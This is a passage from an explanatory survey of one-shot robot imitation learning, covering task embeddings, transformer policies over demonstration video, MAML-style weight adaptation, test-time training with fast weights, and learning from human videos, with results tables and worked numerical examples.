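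The later stages must be harder in themselves, because length alone does not explain the decline. If every stage were equally difficult, the script's 95.8% over two stages would imply about 84% over eight. Duan and colleagues also say that the later stages require more difficult manipulation.

The last column shows results for a policy that receives only the final state of the demonstration. That state fully specifies the task because it shows where each block ends up, but this policy did much worse at five and six stages. It isn't shown the order of operations, which would make the task easier, so it has to work out which block to move first. The final state was the best input with landmarks, but it was worse than the whole recording with towers.

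A fourth policy received only the last frame of every stage. The researchers expected it to do best because these frames in effect divided the demonstration into steps. On six-stage tasks, it succeeded 42.6% of the time, compared with 50.6% for the policy that received the full demonstration. They suspect that temporal dropout, which the fourth policy did not use, had made the other policy more robust.

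### Wrong tasks and dropped blocks

A robot that fails has either pursued the wrong task, an *identification failure*, or pursued the right one and failed to carry out the motion, an *execution failure*. The two call for different remedies. Duan and colleagues tried to separate them by sorting failed runs into three groups. A *wrong move* leaves a layout that is incompatible with the desired one. A *manipulation failure* is irrecoverable, such as a block falling off the table. In a *recoverable failure*, the robot runs out of time. These are the results for eight stages:

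| Outcome | Scripted demonstrator | DAgger | Behavioural cloning | DAgger, final state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 30.9% | 21.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |
| Recoverable failure | 4.3% | 14.1% | 13.5% | 3.6% |
| Manipulation failure | 64.9% | 62.4% | 58.4% | 72.3% |
| Wrong move | 0.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 0.0% |

(The success rates differ by a few points from those in the main results, which is a fair indication of how much weight to put on small gaps.)

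With the DAgger policy, manipulation failures outnumber wrong moves by 26 to 1. This suggests that the policy inferred the task correctly from the demonstrations but could not reliably carry it out. The scripted demonstrator's results support this, because it receives the correct task directly and still has manipulation failures in 64.9% of runs.

However, the categories don't measure understanding directly, and the researchers point out that they can undercount or overcount misread demonstrations. A run that ends when a block falls off the table counts as a manipulation failure, even if the policy might have misread the demonstration later. When the researchers watched the videos, they also found that most "wrong moves" were accidents in which the arm had knocked blocks into the wrong arrangement. The exception was the policy given only the final state, which sometimes chose the wrong block.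 At six stages it made wrong moves in 4.3% of runs, compared with 0.5% for the policy given the full demonstration.

Shorter tasks give better evidence of whether the policy read the demonstration correctly, because fewer runs end early. At two stages the DAgger policy succeeded in 95.3% of runs, so misreading can explain failure in at most 4.7%, and nearly all of those failures were dropped blocks and similar accidents. At eight stages, more than six runs in ten had an irrecoverable accident, so the breakdown of failures is weak evidence of whether the policy would have placed the last few blocks correctly. It is reasonable to conclude that these policies could identify a block layout from one demonstration. But the observations gave exact coordinates for every block, and the task family contained only one kind of operation, so the demonstrations were much harder to misread than a video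 of a kitchen would be.

### Task embeddings

In the next design, *Task-Embedded Control Networks for Few-Shot Imitation Learning* (2018), James, Bloesch and Davison replaced the 32,000 numbers with a vector of twenty. Such a vector is called a *task embedding*, though they call it a "sentence". They trained one network to compute the vector from only the first and last camera images of the demonstration. They trained a second network to take the vector, each new camera image, and measurements of the arm such as its joint angles, and output motor commands.

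The two networks train together on two kinds of error. One is the usual cloning error. The other arranges the vectors so that demonstrations of the same task point in similar directions. If *s* is the vector for one demonstration, *s*⁺ the vector for its own task and *s*⁻ the vector for another task, all of length 1, the penalty is

max(0, 0.1 − *s*·*s*⁺ + *s*·*s*⁻).

If the similarity is 0.70 to the right task and 0.65 to the wrong one, the penalty is 0.05. The penalty is zero once the gap reaches 0.1. When a task has several demonstrations, the system averages their vectors and rescales the result to length 1.

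In a simulated test, an arm had to reach for the one of three targets whose colour matched the demonstration. It succeeded 86.3% of the time. Without the similarity penalty, success fell to 10.5%, below the 33% that an arm with good control would get by choosing at random. In a second test, the arm had to push the correct one of two objects to a red target. With only video of the demonstration, the embedding succeeded 77.3% of the time, and the weight-changing method that Finn, Yu and colleagues had published the year before succeeded 66.4% of the time. The weight-changing method reached 85.8% when the demonstration also included the robot's state and actions.

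James and colleagues also trained a system entirely in simulation, on 1,000 tasks of putting an object into a container, and moved it to a real arm with no further training. Given one real demonstration per task, it succeeded about 73% of the time across 18 tasks. Most failures involved cups or plates, while all the containers in training had been bowls.

Because the vector is short, the robot can store one for every task it has been shown, rather than a separate copy of its weights. Compression can help generalisation too. When the researchers skipped the embedding and gave the control network an image from the demonstration directly, success at pushing fell to 37.6%. Making the vector longer could also hurt, and they suggest that a long vector lets the network encode each training task separately without learning what the tasks have in common. They expected poor results on tasks drastically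 different from those in training. For example, they said a system trained to place objects would not learn to push from a few demonstrations.

### Transformers over video

Two years later, Dasari and Gupta (2020) brought back attention in *Transformers for One-Shot Visual Imitation* and applied it to camera images. They used a transformer, a network built around attention that was by then standard for processing text. Their network first turns each frame from the demonstration video and the robot's own camera into a grid of features. It then uses attention to compare features across places and times, so a patch of the current view that contains a green bottle can draw on the video frames in which a green bottle moves.

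The method has two further additions. For each action, the policy outputs a mixture of two distributions instead of a single average, which avoids the diagonal push between two landmarks. During training, the network also predicts, from its features at two successive moments, the action the robot took in between. This *inverse-dynamics loss* keeps information about motion in the features. With the full data set, leaving it out made the policy more than 25% worse but hardly changed the cloning error in training, so a low cloning error was a poor guide to success on the robot.

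The main test was in simulation, where one model of robot arm demonstrated the tasks and a different model imitated them. Pairing each of four objects with each of four bins gave 16 tasks, with 100 videos and 100 robot recordings for each task. The policy then had to perform the same 16 tasks from new starting positions.

| Method | Reaches the object | Picks it up | Puts it in the right bin |
|---|---|---|---|
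| Transformer | 99.4% | 92.5% | 88.8% |
| LSTM with simpler attention | 38.8% | 26.3% | 23.8% |
| Weight-changing method | 36.9% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Dasari and Gupta use the columns to diagnose failures. Reaching is physically easy, so a robot that goes to the wrong object has probably failed to identify the task, while one that reaches the right object and drops it lacks dexterity. By that measure, the LSTM mainly failed to identify the task. The comparison slightly favors the transformer, because the LSTM trained without the extra losses. Adding them raised the LSTM's rate from about 20% to 40%, still less than half the transformer's.

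They also tried giving the policy only the last frame of the video. That frame shows which object is in which bin, so it specifies the task, but success fell from 88% to 61%. Adding the first frame improved on the single-frame version. James and colleagues had used only the first and last frames, which evidently contain most of the information the robot needs to move one object to one place.

On new objects, however, the transformer succeeded only 23% of the time, against 22% for the LSTM. Dasari and Gupta trained both on 26 objects and tested them on four others. The transformer picked up the right object half the time, about twice as often as the LSTM, but then often chose the wrong bin. The researchers correctly note that a hard-coded routine could handle the bin, but choosing it from the video was part of what the policy was supposed to learn.

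The 88.8% applies to tasks the policy had practised. Chang and Gupta (2023), in *One-shot Visual Imitation via Attributed Waypoints and Demonstration Augmentation*, trained the same model on 14 of the 16 tasks and tested it on the other two. Success dropped to 10%. Every object and every bin still appeared in training, so only the pairing was new. (Zhao Mandi and colleagues later extended the transformer design to a wider set of tasks.)

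Chang and Gupta found part of the reason in the policy's other input, the last six frames of its own run. They had an expert controller take the first step before the policy took over. A first step towards the correct object raised the share of runs that reached it from 12% to 58%, while a first step towards a wrong object raised the share that reached that wrong object from 27% to 50%. Reaching an object takes about 12 steps on average, so a single step saves little distance. The policy evidently inferred its goal more from where it already seemed to be heading than from the video. Attention makes the demonstration available at every step, but a network can reduce its training error without using it.

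### What a fixed summary discards

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *In-Context Learning for Robots*, that two demonstrations can have the same goal but differ in the order of steps, the way the hand makes contact, or the tool. A single summary of the task can erase these differences. Suppose one person puts a mug in a box and then adds a bowl, while another puts the bowl in first. If the first and last frames of the two recordings match, a system that embeds only those frames computes the same vector for both, and no amount of training can recover the order from that vector.

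Using more frames removes this limit, but a fixed vector has another. The system computes the vector once, before the robot moves, and uses it for the whole task, so the control network must infer the current stage from the camera image. With attention, the query changes as the scene changes, so the policy can retrieve one part of the demonstration while grasping the mug and another while placing the bowl.

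The 2017 stacking policy differs from the task-embedding design in that it recalculates the final network's input at every step from a stored record of the demonstration, not in how much information that network receives. It passes 14 numbers to its manipulation network, fewer than the 20 in the task embedding, but each set only has to cover the present moment.

Keeping that record takes more computing resources as demonstrations get longer and more numerous, and it may be unnecessary for simple goals. Some recent work still uses fixed embeddings. *The Imitator Game* (2026), a benchmark for robot imitation, conditions three standard policies on a 256-number vector that a network extracts from four frames of a human video at the start of each run.

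Other recent work tries to keep the detail in a compressed form. In *JEDI*, Liang, He and colleagues (2026) compress a demonstration that would otherwise take about 4,000 tokens (the units a transformer processes) into eight vectors, which the policy attends to. In simulation, they tested whether the policy put two objects into a container in the same order as the demonstration. When the compression was trained only on the cloning error, the policy matched the order in 52.2% of runs, about chance. Yet the two recordings in each training pair had always shared the same order, so retaining it would have helped to predict the actions.

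Liang and colleagues then added a second training target, in which a separate network uses the eight vectors and the robot's current view to predict what the scene will look like at the next important moment of the robot's own run. This alone raised the match only to 56.2%, because much of the next scene is predictable from the current one. The match was 57.4% when they also required the prediction to get worse if vectors from a different task replaced the right ones. It reached 84.1% when they also imposed this requirement for demonstrations of the same task done differently, for example with the objects in the opposite order. A simpler control used the same labels to push the vectors for different orders apart, without predicting anything, and reached 73.5%. The eight vectors had enough room to store the order, but they did so reliably only when training explicitly contrasted one order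 with the other.

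## Policies that change their weights after one demonstration

A demonstration can also serve as training data. The robot adjusts its weights until its actions match the demonstrator's, then runs the adjusted policy. If the weights start out random, this is ordinary behavioural cloning on a single recording, and it fails just as it did for the point robot. *Model-agnostic meta-learning*, or MAML, trains the starting weights so that a small adjustment is enough. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced the method, which works with any model that learns by gradient descent.

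### Training the starting point

Let θ be the policy's weights and L its error, or loss, on one task. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the inner loop takes a step the opposite way:

θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ),

where α is the step size. The outer loop measures the loss of θ′ on *different* data from the same task, and changes θ to reduce that loss across many tasks. MAML therefore scores the policy only after its update.

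Suppose the policy has a single weight θ, the step size is 0.5, and there are two tasks with losses ½θ² and (θ − 3)². The ideal weights are 0 for the first task and 3 for the second. Joint training minimises the sum of the losses before any update, which gives θ = 2. One gradient step from there reaches 3 on the second task but only 1 on the first, leaving a loss of 0.5. From θ = 0, the first task needs no change, and one step reaches the ideal weight of 3 for the second. Starting at 0 therefore solves both tasks after one step, even though the total loss before the step is 9, compared with 3 at θ = 2.

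One step on the more sharply curved loss, (θ − 3)², lands exactly on 3 from any starting point, while one step on ½θ² covers only half the distance to 0. The best starting point is therefore 0, the solution to the task on which the inner loop makes slower progress.

Second derivatives appear because θ′ depends on θ in two ways, directly and through the gradient ∇L(θ). With one weight, the chain rule makes the outer gradient the slope of the loss at θ′ times (1 − αL″(θ)), where L″ is the second derivative. In the example, this factor is 0.5 for the first task and 0 for the second, because the second task's step ends at 3 wherever it starts. A real network has a matrix of second derivatives, and accounting for them takes an extra pass through the network.

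A faster version ignores the second derivatives, which sets the factor to 1. In the example, it still finds θ = 0. Finn and colleagues tested it on a benchmark in which a network learns five kinds of object from one image of each. It scored 48.1%, against 48.7% for full MAML, and network computation was about 33% faster. Most of MAML's benefit apparently comes from measuring the loss after the update.

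"Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks" also compared MAML with joint training on sine waves, where each task had its own amplitude and phase. Joint training gives a network contradictory targets for the same input, as with the point robot that averaged two pushes into a diagonal. Fine-tuning the jointly trained network on five points of a new wave did not produce a good fit. The MAML network could fit the wave, and when all the points lay in one half of the curve, it could still infer the other half.

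### One demonstration, one update

Finn, Yu and colleagues (2017) applied MAML to robots in *One-Shot Visual Imitation Learning via Meta-Learning*. Each training example uses two recordings of one task, as in the work of Duan and colleagues. The inner loop takes a gradient step on the cloning error for the first recording, and the outer loop measures the updated policy's cloning error on the second. At test time the robot updates its weights using the new demonstration, then acts on its camera images and arm position without using the demonstration again.

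Two changes to the network made the gradient step more useful. The first was to feed a vector of learned constants into a hidden layer. The layer's ordinary bias could have the same effect, so the vector doesn't expand what the network can compute. But it gives the outer loop more control over how far a demonstration shifts that bias, and the researchers found that training became much more stable.

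The other change gives the network two final layers. The inner loop uses one of them, with weights *W* and *b*, to compute its loss

Σₜ ‖*W*yₜ + *b* − aₜ‖²,

where yₜ is the output of the last hidden layer at time *t* and aₜ is the demonstrator's action. The updated policy acts through the other final layer, which the demonstration doesn't change. The outer loop trains both, so *W* and *b* become part of a learned loss function whose purpose is to produce a helpful gradient. In a simulated pushing test, the second final layer raised success from 80.6% to 85.8%.

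A learned loss doesn't need the demonstrator's actions. Without them it becomes Σₜ ‖*W*yₜ + *b*‖², which no longer compares the policy's output with anything. The outer loop still compares the updated policy with the recorded actions in the second demonstration, so it can shape *W* and *b* until reducing this quantity moves the policy towards the right task. The robot can then learn a new task from video alone, although the training tasks still need recorded actions. (Later work extended this idea to videos of people.)

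In the pushing test, an arm had to push one of two objects onto a red target. The objects came from 116 shapes, including chess pieces and teddy bears, and 11 of the shapes appeared only in testing. The researchers compared their method with an LSTM that receives the whole demonstration and a policy that receives only the demonstration's final image. All three used the same training data, up to 9,200 demonstrations.

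| Information in the demonstration | LSTM | Final image as input | Weight update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video, arm state and actions | 78.4% | not applicable | 85.8% |
| Video and arm state | 37.6% | 58.1% | 72.5% |
| Video only | 34.2% | 57.0% | 66.4% |

With five full demonstrations instead of one, the weight-updating policy averaged their gradients and reached 88.8%.

The researchers also tested a real PR2 robot, which had to place an object it was holding into one of three containers. They trained it on about 1,300 demonstrations with roughly 100 objects, then tested it on new objects. It placed the object in the right container 90% of the time, or 68.3% when the demonstration was only a video. The paper reports 72 trials in total, but these percentages fit 60 trials better. The LSTM and the final-image policy both succeeded 25% of the time, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing.

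The method learned from camera images with 1,300 recordings, far fewer than the 140,000 Duan and colleagues had used. But every task was to put a held object into a container, and the researchers hand-coded the gripper to open at the end. They also trained the network to predict the container's position. They attribute the LSTM's failure to the modest amount of data, so it is unclear how well it would do with more.

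When the demonstration was only a video, the weight-updating method did worse than the later task-embedding and transformer policies, which take the demonstration as an input.

### How much the update changes

MAML might work because the inner loop substantially changes what the network computes, or because the starting weights already contain features that suit every task and need little adjustment. Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) tested these explanations in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* They trained an image classifier with MAML as usual, then froze some of its layers at test time so that the inner loop could change only the others.

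After one example of each of five classes, the classifier was 46.9% accurate when every layer could change and 46.3% accurate when all layers except the last were frozen. The last layer has to change in this benchmark because the same output may stand for dogs in one task and aeroplanes in the next. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, activity before and after adaptation scored above 0.9 in the earlier layers and below 0.5 in the last layer.

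ANIL ("almost no inner loop") restricts MAML's inner loop to the last layer during training as well as at test time. It roughly matched MAML on images, did at least as well on three simulated control problems, and ran 4.1 times faster at test time. Even with the last layer discarded after training, labeling each new image by how closely its features matched those of the examples gave 48.0% accuracy.

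The inner loop was still important during training. Features from ordinary classification training reached only 39.7% in the same test. Training one network on all the tasks at once, with no task-specific layer, gave 26.5%, worse than the 32.9% from random features, probably because the outputs change meaning between tasks and so give the network contradictory labels. On this benchmark, therefore, MAML mainly produced good features, much like the shared layers in Baxter's theory, with only a small part left to learn for each task.

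Raghu and colleagues did not test imitation, and their result may not fully carry over to it. A robot's outputs usually mean the same thing across tasks, so the same command moves the arm left whether the goal is a cup or a plate. The object the arm approaches has to change, and that depends on earlier layers. In the pushing policy with two final layers, the demonstration does not alter the layer that produces the actions, so all the adaptation happens before it, which is the opposite of ANIL. *Meta-ticket* (2022) notes that BOIL, a classifier that also adapts the earlier layers and freezes the last, outperforms MAML and ANIL when the test data differ from the training data.

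*MoS-VLA* (Zhao, Chinchali and colleagues, 2025) relies even more heavily on feature reuse. It starts from OpenVLA, a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which is a large model that maps images and a language instruction to robot actions. It replaces the model's output layer with 16 parallel ones, trained on data from many laboratories. Each layer outputs an action, and the robot executes a weighted sum of these actions. If one layer outputs (1, 0), another outputs (0, 1), and the demonstrator moved by (1, 1), giving each a weight of 1 reproduces the movement. The system uses the single demonstration only to set the 16 weights, choosing the values that minimise the total absolute error in the actions. This takes a few seconds and no gradient steps.

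After one demonstration, the robot succeeded in 70% of simulated block-lifting trials and 75% of door-opening trials. A real arm succeeded in all ten trials at each of three short tasks: reaching for a block, lifting one and inserting a pen into a holder, though the block stayed in a fixed position in the reaching test. OpenVLA failed every trial, but it received no demonstration, so the comparison doesn't show whether this method uses a demonstration better than others do. The learned weights tended to cluster by laboratory, which suggests that the demonstration mainly helps the model adjust to a new camera and workspace rather than infer a new goal.

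### Comparison with ordinary fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning also takes gradient steps from trained weights, but the earlier training doesn't optimise those weights for the steps that follow. Whether it outperforms MAML depends on the data. *Understanding Transfer Learning and Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Techniques* (2023) describes a 2019 study of image classification in which MAML often did better with shallow networks and familiar kinds of data. Its advantage shrank, and sometimes reversed, with deeper networks or less familiar data. *Is Pre-training Truly Better Than Meta-Learning?* (2023) compared the two methods using the same network and optimiser, and found that on average pretraining did better on data with low diversity and MAML on data with high diversity. For learning from rewards, *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that pretraining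 on many tasks and then fine-tuning did at least as well as three meta-learning algorithms and used less computation.

The comparison closest to one-shot imitation is *Comparing the Efficacy of Fine-Tuning and Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Policy Imitation* (Patacchiola, Hofmann and colleagues, 2023). It used 154 variants of three simulated running and hopping robots, with altered limbs, joints or floor friction. Given 1 to 50 recorded runs, the learner had to copy a policy trained for a new variant. With one run, MAML's average error was 0.04 on the hopping robot and 0.05 on a walking one, compared with 0.07 and 0.09 for fine-tuning a policy pretrained on a single variant. With 25 or more runs, the two methods were essentially equal.

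But ordinary cloning on all the variants MAML had used, followed by fine-tuning, matched or slightly beat MAML with one run and was the best method with more runs. This suggests that varied training data mattered more than optimising the starting point. However, the tasks differed in the robot's body and the floor, and the goal was always to move. Joint training is harder when tasks have conflicting goals, as in the sine-wave example, so the result may not hold when a demonstration has to show which of several objects to pick up.

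Patacchiola and colleagues also tried fine-tuning only the last layer, which did worse than training from scratch. They suggest that their network, with just two hidden layers, had few features to reuse. Its pretraining on a single variant may also have contributed to the poor result.

MAML remains in use. *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines it with a policy that also takes a demonstration and an instruction as inputs. The researchers trained the policy on ten simulated tasks and tested it on five others, such as opening a drawer and pulling a lever. After 200 updates on ten demonstrations of each new task, it succeeded 57.9% of the time. The same network without MAML training reached 55.5%, a gap smaller than the variation between evaluation runs.

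The amount of adaptation made a much larger difference:

| Updates on the new task | Success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% |
| 1 | 14.4% |
| 5 | 23.2% |
| 50 | 35.4% |
| 100 | 54.7% |
| 200 | 56.8% |
| 500 | 56.2% |

These scores average the five best saved versions of the policy for each task, so they somewhat overstate its performance. MAML had trained the policy to adapt in a single inner step, but one step at test time achieved little. The 7.8% also shows that taking the demonstration as an input was not nearly enough alone. With 200 updates but only one demonstration per task, the policy succeeded 45.2% of the time, mostly because of near-perfect scores on closing a door and opening a drawer. It succeeded on the other three tasks between 3% and 15% of the time.

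### Updating the weights during execution

The methods above update the weights before the robot starts the task. *RoboTTT* (Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues, 2026) updates some of them at every time step, both while the robot watches a demonstration and while it acts. These *fast weights* are a small set of parameters, and the model's other weights stay fixed while it runs. The general technique is called *test-time training*. RoboTTT adds fast weights to GR00T N1.7, a VLA from Nvidia, by inserting a small two-layer network into each of the 16 layers that generate its actions.

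At time *t*, learned projections turn the policy's current features into a key Kₜ, a value Vₜ and a query Qₜ. One gradient step trains the small network *f* to produce the value from the key:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇‖*f*(Kₜ; Wₜ₋₁) − Vₜ‖²,

where W stands for the fast weights and η is the step size. The policy then computes *f*(Qₜ; Wₜ) and uses the result in choosing its action.

Suppose *f* multiplies its input by one fast weight, which starts at 0, and η is 0.25. A key of 1 arrives with a value of 2. The squared error has a gradient of −4, so the weight rises to 1. If the same pair arrives again, the weight rises to 1.5. A later query of 1 returns 1.5, which is close to the original value of 2. The fast weights act as a memory of fixed size, in which repetition strengthens an association.

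Predicting values from keys is useful only because the outer loop trains the projections and the initial fast weights, W₀, to reduce the error in the robot's actions. The outer loop can also learn the step size. Its gradients pass through the inner updates, as in MAML. To limit the memory this takes, the researchers divide long recordings into segments and carry the fast weights, but not the gradients, from one segment to the next.

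The one-shot test used an electronic circuit kit with 80 configurations, which differ in their components, number of pieces and order of assembly. The researchers trained the policy on 20 of them. For each, they paired videos of a person assembling the circuit by hand with recordings of the robot doing the same assembly. The fast weights changed in response to the human video, and the outer loop measured the action error only on the robot recordings. The instruction was always "assemble circuit", so only the video identified the configuration.

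Given one human video of an unseen configuration, RoboTTT built the circuit in 6 of 10 trials. The baseline, Gated DeltaNet, is a recurrent memory that also has a fixed size but updates by a linear rule instead of gradient descent. It failed all 10 of its trials, choosing the wrong components or assembling them in the wrong order. When the instruction named the configuration in words, it completed 8 of 20 circuits. It therefore had at least some of the necessary motor skill, and it failed with video mainly because it did not correctly identify the configuration.

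This is good evidence that RoboTTT can learn a task from a video. But it had only ten trials, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. The researchers did not compare it with a transformer that attends directly to the video, so the test doesn't establish that fast weights are the best way to store a demonstration. The unseen circuits came from the same kit as the training circuits, so the test mostly covers new combinations of familiar operations.

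The fast weights also helped on long tasks without a demonstration, where they stored the robot's own history. Across three assembly tasks, RoboTTT earned 79% of the available points for completed steps, compared with 56% for Gated DeltaNet and 42% for the original GR00T, which uses only the current observation. On a ten-stage assembly lasting about five minutes, RoboTTT finished 2 of 10 trials and the other models finished none. Increasing the length of pretraining sequences from 1,000 time steps, about half a minute, to 8,000 raised the average score from 43.9% to 71.5%. Replacing the two-layer fast network with a linear one reduced performance by 27% on one task.

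### Learning from the robot's own mistakes

Jiang and colleagues also trained RoboTTT to correct itself during a run, using a procedure called *DAgger Distillation*. In their version of DAgger, a person takes over whenever the robot makes a mistake. Ordinary training would use the person's corrections as targets and discard the robot's bad actions. DAgger Distillation updates the fast weights on the whole sequence, including the mistakes, but computes the outer loss only on the corrections. The policy therefore learns what to do after a particular mistake without learning to make it.

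The researchers collected 100 corrected runs of a toy-car assembly. Ordinary training on the corrections improved the two policies with memory by 13% on average, while DAgger Distillation improved RoboTTT by 36% and Gated DeltaNet by 29%. In one run, RoboTTT missed a screw twice before succeeding. Gated DeltaNet gained nearly as much as RoboTTT, so most of the benefit probably comes from training with mistakes as context, which doesn't require fast weights.

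### Costs and failures

| Method | What a new demonstration changes | Cost | What remains after the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention with fixed weights | Only the input | No training, but each action costs more with a longer demonstration | The stored demonstration |
| MAML, as in Finn and colleagues | Most of the policy's weights | One to five gradient steps | A separate set of weights for each task |
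| Zhao and colleagues | 16 mixing weights | A few seconds, without gradients | 16 numbers for each setting |
| Jiang and colleagues | Fast weights | One gradient step per time step, at constant cost | Nothing, unless the system saves the fast weights |

Adaptation with MAML can take much longer than the table suggests. Shang and colleagues used 200 updates, which took 39 seconds per task on a data-centre graphics processor. The resulting policy runs without further training, and more data can improve it later. RoboTTT starts every run from W₀, so to repeat a task it would have to process the demonstration again or reload saved fast weights. Training RoboTTT also takes a lot of compute, and longer sequences require more.

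Updating a policy's weights can go wrong, a risk that fixed policies avoid. When Shang and colleagues taught a real robot to stack one cube on another, it succeeded in 1 of 10 trials after 300 updates, 9 of 10 after 500 and 2 of 10 after 800. Someone with a single demonstration has no second recording for choosing the number of updates, and would have to test the policy on the robot to find it. Fast weights avoid this choice because the outer loop trains the update rule, but they can fail when a run lasts much longer than the training sequences. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is why RoboTTT did worse after pretraining on short sequences.

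A gradient step also doesn't guarantee that the policy will use the demonstration. If the starting weights already give low error on every training task, perhaps because the scene alone reveals the goal, making the step more informative would barely reduce the outer-loop loss. A new demonstration may then change the weights without changing which task the robot performs.

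## Learning from a video of a person

A video of a person lacks the motor commands that a robot's own recording includes for every movement, and it is usually shot from a different viewpoint than the robot's camera. The person's motion may also be impossible for the robot. For example, a person might lift the lid off a pot with one hand and drop in an egg with the other. A robot with one arm has to put the lid down before it picks up the egg, and the video doesn't show that step.

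The *embodiment gap* is the difference in body, senses and possible motions between demonstrator and robot. Tracking the person's hand and converting its path into gripper commands closes only part of this gap. Yu and Finn (2018) point out in *One-shot imitation from watching videos* that a task depends much more on how a motion affects the objects than on the motion itself. People also often move faster than robots, so the timing differs.

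A policy must therefore relate what a person does to what the robot should do. Many methods learn this relation from *paired data*, recordings of a person and a robot doing the same task. Others match separate collections of human and robot videos automatically, or rely on a manually written conversion from the human hand to the robot's gripper.

### How a loss can work without action labels

*One-Shot Imitation from Observing Humans via Domain-Adaptive Meta-Learning* (Yu, Finn and colleagues, 2018) extended MAML to human video. The inner loop uses a video of a person, and the outer loop uses a recording of a robot doing the same task. As in the video-only version by Finn and colleagues, the inner loop reduces a learned loss that depends only on the network's internal activity as it processes the video.

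A policy with one weight *w* shows how this can work. The robot goes to a red cup if *w* is positive and to a blue cup if *w* is negative. Let *m* be 1 when the person in the video reaches for the red cup and −1 when the person reaches for the blue one. Suppose the network's internal activity is *wm* and the learned loss is

(*wm* + *b*)²,

where *b* is a constant set by the outer loop. If *w* starts at 0, the gradient is 2*bm*, and a step of size 0.5 changes *w* to −*bm*. With *b* = −1, the new weight equals *m*, so the robot goes to the cup that the person chose. With *b* = 1 it would go to the wrong cup every time, and its actions would disagree with the robot recordings. The outer loop therefore learns *b* = −1. The robot's actions determine the loss during training, and afterwards the loss can produce a useful update from video alone.

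The update in this example only selects a cup. The robot must already be able to reach for one, which it learns from the robot recordings. Yu and colleagues similarly describe their loss as directing the policy towards the right visual cues.

The action-free loss of Finn and colleagues treated each frame separately and added up the results. But a single frame of a hand between two objects may not show which one the person is about to push. Yu and colleagues' loss combines information from neighbouring frames, so it can respond to the direction of movement. Yu and colleagues compared the two losses on a PR2 robot, along with an LSTM that reads the whole video and a policy that receives only its last frame.

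| Method | Placing | Pushing | Picking and placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 33.3% | 33.3% | 5.6% |
| Last frame as input | 36.1% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Learned loss, separate frames | 76.7% | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| Learned loss, combined frames | 93.8% | 88.9% | 80.0% |

Yu and colleagues trained on 1,293 robot demonstrations of placing, 640 of pushing and 1,008 of picking and placing, with an equal number of human videos. The test objects and the person in the videos were new, but the robot had practised each kind of motion. In the placing test, the robot had to choose among three containers, and the LSTM did no better than guessing. They suggest that the LSTM needed more data.

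In another pushing test, people used a phone to record the demonstrations in a different room. The table below shows the outcomes of 33 trials for each background.

| Background in the human video | Success | Wrong object | Failed push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 27 | 1 | 5 |
| New background A | 22 | 5 | 6 |
| New background B | 24 | 4 | 5 |

Unfamiliar backgrounds mainly caused identification failures and hardly affected execution failures. We would expect this if the robot learns which object to push from the video and how to push it from earlier training. Yu and colleagues say that their experiments do not show a robot learning an entirely new motion.

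### Giving the policy the video directly

*Vid2Robot* (Jain, Attarian and colleagues, 2024) presents a policy with fixed weights that takes a human video as input. The policy compresses 16 frames of the video into 64 vectors, and the last 8 frames from the robot's camera into another 64. It then uses attention to retrieve the information in the video that is relevant to the robot's current situation, and outputs the next arm movements.

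The training data consisted of pairs from three sources. About 90% of the examples paired two robot recordings made under the same written instruction in different settings. Another 5% paired existing robot recordings with videos of people following the same instructions, which required no new robot recordings but added no new tasks. The last 5% paired videos of a person with recordings of a robot doing the same task in the same place. The full dataset had roughly 100,000 robot recordings and 10,000 human videos.

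Action errors alone were a weak training signal for such a large network. Jain and colleagues added losses that encourage similar features for frames at the same stage of a task, for whole videos of the same task, and for a video and its written instructions. In a separate comparison, these additions raised the success rate from 45% to 61%. The loss based on written instructions contributed only one or two percentage points.

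The main test covered nine tasks, with eight trials of each. The researchers compared Vid2Robot with BC-Z, an earlier video-conditioned policy, which they trained on the same data.

| Demonstration | BC-Z | Vid2Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot video | 52.6% | 54.9% |
| Human video | 30.6% | 52.8% |

When a person replaced the robot as demonstrator, BC-Z's success rate fell by 22 points but Vid2Robot's fell by only two, so most of Vid2Robot's remaining failures probably have little to do with the human body in the video. Vid2Robot reached the right object in 78% of trials, but it also grasped the object and released it in the right place in only about 57% of all trials.

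These were all training tasks, and only the videos and the arrangement of the scene were new. The robot could also infer part of the task from the scene. When the researchers replaced the video with blank frames, Vid2Robot still succeeded in 23% of trials on three tasks. The main test used a different mix of tasks, so the difference between 52.8% and 23% does not exactly measure the video's contribution.

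Jain and colleagues also showed the robot a motion on one object and gave it different objects to handle. For example, the video might show a person standing a drinks can upright when the robot had a soft toy in front of it. Vid2Robot succeeded in 34% of these trials, compared with 17.5% for BC-Z. The training pairs had always included the demonstrated object in the robot's scene, so these trials went beyond the training, although the robot had already learned the motions.

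### When the person does the task differently

Collecting paired human and robot videos takes work, especially for long tasks, but large unpaired collections already exist. XSkill, an earlier method, uses such collections to learn features that give similar-looking frames similar vectors. It trains the policy with robot videos as demonstrations, then uses a human video at test time. This works only if the person and the robot do the task in a similar way. Otherwise "the method immediately falls apart", says Sanjiban Choudhury of Cornell University in Neuroscience News' *AI Teaches Robots Tasks from a Single How-To Video*.

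*One-Shot Imitation under Mismatched Execution* (Kedia, Dan, Choudhury and colleagues, 2024) introduces RHyME, a method designed for this problem. RHyME creates its own pairs of robot and human videos by dividing each long robot recording into short clips, finding the most similar human clip for each one, and joining the human clips into an artificial demonstration. The policy then trains on the robot's actions, with either the original robot video or the artificial human one as input. At test time it receives a real human video.

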